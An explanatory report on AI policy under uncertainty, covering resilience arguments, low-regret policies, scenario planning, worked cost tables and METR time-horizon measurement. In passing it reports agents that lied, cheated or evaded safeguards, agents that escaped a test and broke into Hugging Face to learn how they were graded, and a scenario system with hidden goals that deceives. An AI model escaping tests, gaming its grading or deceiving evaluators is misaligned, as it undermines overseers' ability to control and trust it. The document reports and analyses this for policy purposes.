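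Cotra still sees a chance of agreement in time. There are now thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards, and researchers no longer have to argue about whether people would connect such agents to the internet. Cotra therefore shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of proof but disagrees with them about the danger. If Cotra is right, the speed of the research matters as much as its quality, and a government that insists on strong evidence ought to fund a lot of research.

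### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want such spending as part of a policy they call resilience. This means preparing society so that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, is less likely to cause harm, and any harm is less severe. They want this preparation to start now, but they want restrictions to wait for evidence.

Much of that preparation happens outside the AI model. A fraudster who wants an employee's password may use AI to search social media and write a convincing email. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so training the model to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop fraudsters. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay favours defending against biological attacks in a similar way,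 by checking orders for dangerous materials. It also recommends early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of serious failures and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws in their own code.

The essay points out that little is known about how criminals use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it includes only the incidents journalists noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on such questions, monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and count the knowledge gained from a policy among its benefits.

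They firmly oppose nonproliferation, or keeping powerful models in few hands, because they think it would concentrate power and deny defenders tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. They admit that making models freely available would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one ever appeared. Because of this conflict, they doubt that a compromise between the two camps would work, although some measures, such as transparency, help in either case. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open-source models. Their argument is not against regulation in general, and a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that it does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

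Resilience takes time to build, which is its weakness. Project Glasswing gave defenders the kind of head start that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but maintainers still could not repair flaws as fast as AI found them. The lead-time argument applies to defences as much as to restrictions, so policymakers who rely on resilience still have to guess roughly how much time is left.

Slow adoption is only one reason for their confidence about safety. They also argue that an organisation will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has behaved well in minor ones. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. For systems that only pretend to behave, they rely on monitoring, limited access rights and automatic shut-offs, and they regard deception as an engineering problem. The guide from September 2025 says that a reader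 can coherently accept their economic argument without accepting the one about safety, a distinction that became important in 2026.

### How the view has fared in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This was an awkward case for a theory in which risks arise when people deploy AI, because nobody had deployed these agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also acknowledge that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI agents will shift the advantage in that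 field towards attackers, and want urgent action.

They still regard the incidents mainly as security failures, and say that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, more investment in controlling agents, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They describe such standards as a way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase, but they mean something much milder than a pause.

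They think events proved them right in predicting that dangerous behaviour would show up gradually, because these agents attracted wide publicity while still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is some evidence that warning signs will appear gradually. But an agent that hid its actions well would not appear in the record, so the known incidents will make AI agents look clumsy whether or not there are others that nobody has detected.

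The two have also become more careful about AI that improves itself. In the 2025 guide they said their framework would hold even for such AI, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system and no change to its design can remove them. In July 2026 Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He still argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, STABL, which will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that the first agents produced.

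Those trials could show signs that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. So could tests of two predictions in the original essay, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The essay also treats the speed of adoption in high-stakes work as a key figure to watch, because regulators might be too late to intervene if adoption were very rapid. The guide describes plans for an early warning system to show when agents have become capable enough to transform a given field. Agents reaching that level would not refute the theory, which holds that capability alone changes little, but it would test the claims about outside obstacles much more severely.

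The same guide says that if the theory is wrong, it will probably be "wrong wholesale". A government that follows the guide's advice should therefore watch the early signs closely, because the most conclusive evidence against the theory would be sudden, widespread harm.

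## The case for choosing policies that hold up whoever is right

The two camps are unlikely to persuade each other soon, and many policy researchers think governments shouldn't wait for them to agree. These researchers look for measures that would be worth having whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, and whether or not it turns out to be dangerous. People with very different forecasts could then support the same policy for different reasons.

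In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI research. The experts disagreed about how likely such automation was to speed up AI progress dramatically, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the possibility warrants preparation now. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a similar discussion, in which estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely but participants still saw a case for planning early. People who attend such meetings already take the subject seriously, so their agreement is weaker evidence for early planning than it looks.

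Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to act later. They warn that if governments put this work off until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar argument about national security. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

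### Preparing without a date

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues develops this view in most detail. The researchers disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of it and sometimes cited papers that didn't exist, so the team checked every reference. They noticed no consistent slant in the errors but stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. The companies that built these models also have a large stake in AI policy.

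Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a date and plan around it. An official would look for futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and would catch the government unprepared. AGI arriving in 2028 could qualify even if the official thinks it unlikely.

The next step is to sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are useful on any timeline, such as hiring people who understand AI, building the capacity to test models, and maintaining forums where countries can coordinate. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs before acting assumes it is further off. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

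A government that waits for evidence before acting still needs to make some preparations. It can respond to job losses as they appear only if it already has the means. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislative and administrative work.

RAND's researchers also recommend triggers, observable events that would prompt officials to reconsider their plans. They give two examples: AI systems independently completing several-week software projects, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine a plan that assumed long timelines. The second is hard for outsiders to see because AI companies hold the data and may not want to share it unless their competitors do too.

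The RAND researchers caution against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks that people expected to last for years, yet none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to know in advance what crossing a threshold will mean or how best to respond. A RAND trigger therefore starts a review, and officials still have to decide what to do.

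### What makes a policy low-regret

A low-regret policy has few downsides if the feared outcome never comes, and helps a good deal if it does. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 23 such policies in response to the AI employees' open letter. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research. They were much less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, and they weren't certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

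The Institute for Progress team therefore set five criteria for policies. A policy should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. It should not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

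*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside AI companies. It also recommends spending $80 million a year on an early warning system for diseases, which would look for unfamiliar genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics. This is probably the easiest item to defend, since it would help against a natural pandemic as well as an engineered one.

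The team also wants research on verification, meaning ways to check what a data centre is being used for without exposing its secrets. The United States and China could then make an agreement about AI without having to trust each other. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Verification research is more of a gamble than disease monitoring because it has little use unless governments want an agreement. If they do, they will probably want verification quickly.

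A fourth proposal, tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, is more contentious. Fist and colleagues estimate that the US leads China by about eight months. They think these controls could extend the lead to more than two years if the US also stops Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, protects its models from theft and makes data centres easier to build. The extra time would let the US deal with risks without falling behind.

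Preparation can also reduce the need for harsher measures. Fist and colleagues suggest that if software had been much more secure at the start of 2026, the US government might not have responded to the release of Claude Fable by restricting its deployment.

### Planning for several futures

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail. Its makers also use single scenarios to test policies, as they explain in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). They try to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and they think many proposals for handling AGI fail this test. The method is good at finding a step that wouldn't work but less good at detecting that a plan works in only one future, which is why some governments plan with several scenarios at once.

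Britain's Government Office for Science produced its first set of scenarios with the help of more than 70 experts and published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it, and described two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

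The new edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and again describes five futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and the leading system has hidden goals. The report gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and work out what it would change.

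If Britain relied on testing frontier models before release, the policy would work reasonably well in the Slow Burn scenario, because defences mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and users can easily remove the safeguards, so a bad test result would do little to stop them spreading. In Take-Off, Britain gets limited access to the most advanced American systems several months after the US government does, and the leading system is good at deception, so a clean result might mean nothing. Manual backups for power and water would be useful in all three scenarios, though perhaps not enough in Take-Off.

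The scenarios can also reveal problems that a department would miss by looking only at its own area. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes unemployment to recession levels, and only half of the people it replaces find new work. Income tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises. A retraining scheme that depended on income tax would therefore run short of money just when people needed the scheme most.

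If a plan fails in one of the five scenarios, an official still has to decide how much to spend on fixing it, and that depends partly on how likely the scenario is. The scenarios may also assume that AI progresses too slowly, so a plan that works in all five could still come too late. Even in Take-Off, AI doesn't outperform experts across the board until 2029, whereas some leaders of frontier AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Sarma and colleagues.

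Other scenario writers are similarly cautious about probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) found too little evidence to rule out any of the OECD's four scenarios, according to the newspaper Northlines. Their work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which assesses the science but doesn't make policy. Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the 2026 edition that departments across government have used the earlier British scenarios to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

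### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND also runs two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, in which 10 to 16 players act as senior US officials advising the president during an AI emergency. They get a briefing on the crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn of a new development that usually makes the situation worse.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an attack on the computers that control cars, drones, robots and public utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

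The players' preferred responses conflicted depending on who was behind the attack. If China was, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was, they needed China's help to lock down networks. But they also found what they called "no-regret" responses, which they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

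Another game produced less agreement. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players hear that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Some players worried most about falling behind and wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Others worried more about safety and would give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. They agreed that the government needed to understand frontier AI better and have a way of working with the companies, but disagreed about what it should do then.

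These games show what people choose under pressure, which may not be what would work. The first game was run four times with 50 players in total, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players were advising an imaginary president. RAND listed capabilities and plans that the real government might want, but it is hard to link the games to a particular decision, as it is with the British scenarios.

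### A worked example

People can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government can wait, prepare or restrict AI development, and that the total cost of each choice, including any damage from AI, is as follows.

| Policy | Cost if powerful AI comes soon and is dangerous | Cost if not |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 0 |
| Preparing | 40 | 2 |
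| Restricting | 25 | 30 |

Let *p* be the probability that powerful AI comes soon and is dangerous. The expected cost of each policy is the average of its two costs, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

- waiting: 100*p*
- preparing: 40*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 38*p*
- restricting: 25*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 5*p*

Preparing is cheaper than waiting when 2 + 38*p* < 100*p*, or when *p* is above 2/62 (about 3%). It is cheaper than restricting when 2 + 38*p* < 30 − 5*p*, or when *p* is below 28/43 (about 65%). Two officials who put the danger at 3.3% and 65% should therefore both choose to prepare, even though one estimate is nearly twenty times the other.

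They wouldn't be equally keen, though. At a probability of 30%, preparing has an expected cost of 13.4, less than half that of either alternative. At 4%, its expected cost is 3.5, compared with 4 for waiting, so a sceptic could stop supporting it if it turned out to be only slightly more expensive than promised.

An official who refuses to name any probability can compare regrets instead. A policy's regret is how much worse it turned out than the policy that would have been best, given what happened. If the danger is real, restricting would have been best, and the regret is 75 for waiting and 15 for preparing. If the danger isn't real, waiting would have been best, and the regret is 30 for restricting and 2 for preparing. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is preparing, with a largest regret of 15, compared with 30 for restricting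 and 75 for waiting.

This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can justify a precise probability of catastrophe. An official doesn't need one, as long as the true figure plausibly lies between 3% and 65%. But the costs in the table are guesses too, and some people's probability estimates differ by far more than a factor of twenty, as experts' and forecasters' estimates of extinction risk did in the 2022 tournament. The danger in this example is broader than extinction, but anyone who puts its probability at 1% should still wait.

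The regret rule has a weakness too, because adding an option that it rejects can change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose someone adds a total shutdown of AI, which costs 5 if the danger is real and 200 if it isn't. The shutdown's largest regret is 200, so the rule wouldn't recommend it. But the shutdown is the best policy if the danger is real, so adding it raises the largest regret of preparing to 35, while that of restricting stays at 30. The rule now recommends restricting instead of preparing. The range in which preparing has the lowest expected cost doesn't change.

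### If preparing costs more or achieves less

The result also depends on preparation being fairly cheap and effective. The next table changes only the figures for preparation.

| Version of preparing | Cost if dangerous | Cost if not | Cheapest when the probability is | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 2 | 3–65% | 15 |
| Costs 10 more in either case | 50 | 12 | 19–42% | 25 |
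| Prevents less damage | 70 | 2 | 6–38% | 45 |
| Both | 80 | 12 | never | 55 |

With an extra cost of 10, preparing still has the smallest maximum regret, but the probabilities held by people who agree on it can now differ only by a factor of about two. If the extra cost is above roughly 16, preparing isn't the cheapest policy at any probability.

The result changes if preparation is less effective. An official who puts the danger at 20% should still prepare, but the regret rule now favors restricting, because its largest regret is only 30. The official then has to decide whether to trust a rough probability or guard against the worst mistake.

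### Costs that a list can hide

A policy that looks cheap may do harm that doesn't appear in any budget. Sarma and colleagues note that premature regulation can favour large companies, which find it easier to comply than start-ups do, and can hold back open models and useful research. Nobody can count the inventions that people don't pursue as a result. RAND's researchers also warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. Each of 23 measures may be reasonable by itself, but together they would take a great deal of money and political attention.

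The Institute for Progress's third criterion also lets a measure qualify if it either costs little or brings clear benefits, so an expensive measure can pass. One recommendation is to expand America's electricity supply for data centres, partly through a fund that could raise an estimated $15–25 billion over five years from the largest cloud companies alone. That is a large expense, though it may well be worthwhile. Another recommendation is to make data centres easier to build. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that a large majority of Americans told Gallup they would oppose one in their area, and suggest building only in communities that opt in and get guaranteed benefits in return.

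Whether these items hold up also depends on who is right. People who want a pause would think more data centres bring the danger closer. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few actors, which is much the same as what chip controls are meant to do. The controls could also harm the talks with China recommended in the same list, although Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the US more leverage. Whether these measures are low-regret depends mostly on one's view of competition with China. The case for disease monitoring and a better-funded CAISI depends much less on that view.

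### If events move faster than institutions

Adapting step by step works only if each step is quick enough. Suppose a government takes three months to notice that AI has reached a trigger for action, three more to assess what this means, a year to pass a law, and six months to hire people and put the law into effect. These figures are invented, but a total of two years would be fast for many laws.

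According to the Government Office for Science, METR estimated in February 2026 that the best models had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning they could complete software tasks that take a person that long with a 50% success rate. If a government started work on a new law at that point and time horizons doubled every seven months, they would reach about 130 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, by the time the law took effect two years later. If they doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026, they would reach about 770 hours, or more than four months of work. The law might still suit the AI systems of the day if the seven-month rate held, but at the four-month rate it would probably be out of date when it took effect.

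Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the preparation they recommend could come too late if the shortest credible timelines are right. They see this as a reason to begin at once with whatever governments can do quickly, and to track several indicators continuously because annual reviews would be too slow. Continuous tracking would shorten the first step of the process but not the legislation.

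Governments could save more time by deciding in advance what they will do when AI reaches a threshold, but RAND's researchers distrust this kind of trip wire. The Institute for Progress goes a little further than RAND and wants CAISI to draft thresholds now, along with plans for moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety, defence and useful applications. But crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider such a move, without committing them to it. Both groups want to leave room for judgement, which takes time that a government may not have.

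In the worked example, preparing late would prevent little damage. If preparation reduced the loss from a dangerous outcome only from 100 to 90, it would have the lowest expected loss only when the probability of that outcome was between about 17% and 30%, and its largest regret would be 65. An official who thinks AI could advance too fast for preparation to help much can't avoid the argument about timelines by choosing this middle option.

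## Whether AI progress can be tracked on one scale

Officials who plan around time horizons should know where the figures come from and how wrong they could be.

An ordinary benchmark can track progress only until the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. When MMLU, a test of general knowledge, appeared in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and its successors stalled at around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A harder test can replace a saturated one, but nobody can say how 45% on the new test compares with 90% on the old one, so the two sets of scores don't form a single trend.

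### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from questions that take a few seconds to projects that take about 30 hours. METR pays specialists to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for 2 hours and 8 hours, that is 4 hours). Where it has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this is the case for 29% of the tasks.

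Next, the AI system attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*, falling from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

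The formula is easier to use by hand in terms of odds, because it implies that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. Suppose an invented model gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each time the tasks get four times longer, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so β is 1. The curve crosses 50% at 4 hours and 80% at 1 hour. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon could still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Real results never fit a curve this exactly, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

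The two horizons can be far apart. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success but little more than one hour for 80%. The second figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the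 code they worked on, so a programmer who knew the project might need much less time.

### A trend that depends on the tasks

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, used a larger suite of 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows three- to fourfold in a year at the original rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

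Some of the difference came from the tasks rather than the AI. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but acknowledges it measures something slightly different.

On other tasks, time horizons grow at a similar rate but differ in length. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, they doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. But *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

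Forecasts that extend the trend can be too low or too high. In January, Cotra took the long-run trend, added a little for a possible speed-up, and guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the guess much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. AI companies can't keep increasing their spending on it as quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

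### When the long tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026 it had few that were long enough. The January suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in that range at least some of the time.

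METR's 95% interval for that model ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch up just below the maximum, but here the interval widens because the model fails too few tasks to set an upper bound on the estimate. The problem is easy to see from the interval, but not from the point estimate alone.

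Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would raise the total to $32,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

METR nevertheless published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require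 judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How much the analysis changes the answer

As a suite runs out of hard tasks, its results depend more on the method of analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then estimated how much other reasonable analytical choices would change the results.

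| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

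A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans are harder to correct. METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks that appear longest probably include several with overestimated lengths, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

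*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates human times, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis.

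If every horizon is 2.3 times too high, the line on a logarithmic chart is too high but has the same slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. The choice of tasks can also change the slope, as it did when the estimated doubling time went from 165 to 131 days. So the finding that horizons have grown exponentially looks solid for this kind of task, but the exact doubling time is less certain, and the horizon of any one new model is quite uncertain.

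### What the uncertainty does to a deadline

Suppose an official wants to know when AI will have a 50% horizon of 167 hours, or about one working month. If *H* is the current horizon and *d* the doubling time in months, the wait is *d* × log₂(167/*H*). Starting from METR's figures for Mythos Preview, it comes to:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
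| 8.5 hours | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 14 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 6 months | 11 months |

The month-long horizon could arrive about 6 to 30 months after spring 2026, or between autumn 2026 and autumn 2028. The extremes combine the ends of the interval with the two doubling times, so the middle row is a better guide, but even its estimates differ by ten months.

Uncertainty about the starting point matters nearly as much as whether progress is speeding up, which is the subject of much of the public argument. With a four-month doubling time, moving from one end of METR's interval for the starting point to the other changes the wait by 11 months. Changing the doubling time while starting from 8.5 hours changes it by 13 months. Paying for longer tasks and more measurements of how long humans take would therefore be a cheap way to make plans more precise.

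Thresholds have the same problem. METR's early 2026 suite had no task over 30 hours, so it could not have shown whether a model had reached RAND's trigger of several-week software projects. Any rule based on a time horizon also has to specify which part of the interval counts. Mythos Preview would have passed a 40-hour threshold at the upper end of its interval, although its headline figure was less than half that threshold. Using the upper end is cautious, but it would restrict a developer partly because METR had too few long tasks.

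### An index made from many benchmarks

Epoch AI deals with saturation differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, and it gives every model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses all the values together so that the formula matches the published scores as closely as possible. In the following invented example, *a* is 1 for both benchmarks.

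| Model | Capability | Score on easy benchmark (*D* = 0) | Score on hard benchmark (*D* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

B and C score almost the same on the easy benchmark but 46 points apart on the hard one. Once a benchmark saturates, newer and harder ones can distinguish the best models. Not every model needs to be tested on every benchmark. If A had been tested only on the easy one and C only on the hard one, B's results on both would still let us compare A and C. The method fails only if nobody produces hard enough benchmarks, or if too few models are tested on both old and new ones.

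The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the index isn't tied to anything outside it. People can understand a four-hour time horizon without having heard of METR, but they can interpret an index score of 150 only by comparing it with other models' scores. Epoch AI's score for GPT-5 went from about 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

The two methods are similar, although their charts look different. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon represents capability and the logarithm of human time represents difficulty. Steady progress therefore appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart but as an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon in hours. Two officials who had each seen only one of these charts might form very different impressions of the same progress.

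Since METR's old chart ended with Mythos Preview, people have also estimated newer models' horizons from their index scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that this method gives the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data on work inside the company. The messiness of real work may explain much of the gap, but the conversion is also uncertain because it extrapolates the relation between index scores and horizons beyond the range where METR's old suite could check it.

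### Whether "twice as capable" means anything

A scale can rank things correctly without measuring the distances between them. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Diamond, at 10, is several times harder than corundum, at 9, but other one-point steps are much smaller. Critics of AI capability scales think that a higher score is, similarly, fairly good evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better.

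A model that scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is not 25% more capable than one that scores 120, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. The gaps between scores also depend on the assumed shape of the curves that relate scores to benchmark results. Stretching the upper half of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would leave the predicted benchmark results unchanged.

Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, so one horizon can be twice another, but that doesn't necessarily make the model twice as capable. METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to hours, AI would have gained more capability in those months than in its whole previous history, which is hard to believe.

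Counting doublings instead of hours avoids that absurdity, but only if each doubling is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by refitting METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason why difficulty should rise evenly for tasks longer than the current ones. A 100-hour task might be only slightly harder for AI than a 20-hour one, or it might be much harder.

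There may also be no single quantity to measure. Suppose one model scores 80% on coding and 50% on judgement, and another scores 60% and 65%. The first model ranks higher, by 71 to 61.5, if coding makes up 70% of the index, but the second ranks higher, by 63.5 to 59, if coding makes up 30%. So the ranking can depend on the mix of tests, and that mix changes over time. Epoch AI's index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when the first "thinking" models came out. Around the same time, many new benchmarks appeared in maths and coding, where those models are strongest, which could account for part of the acceleration.

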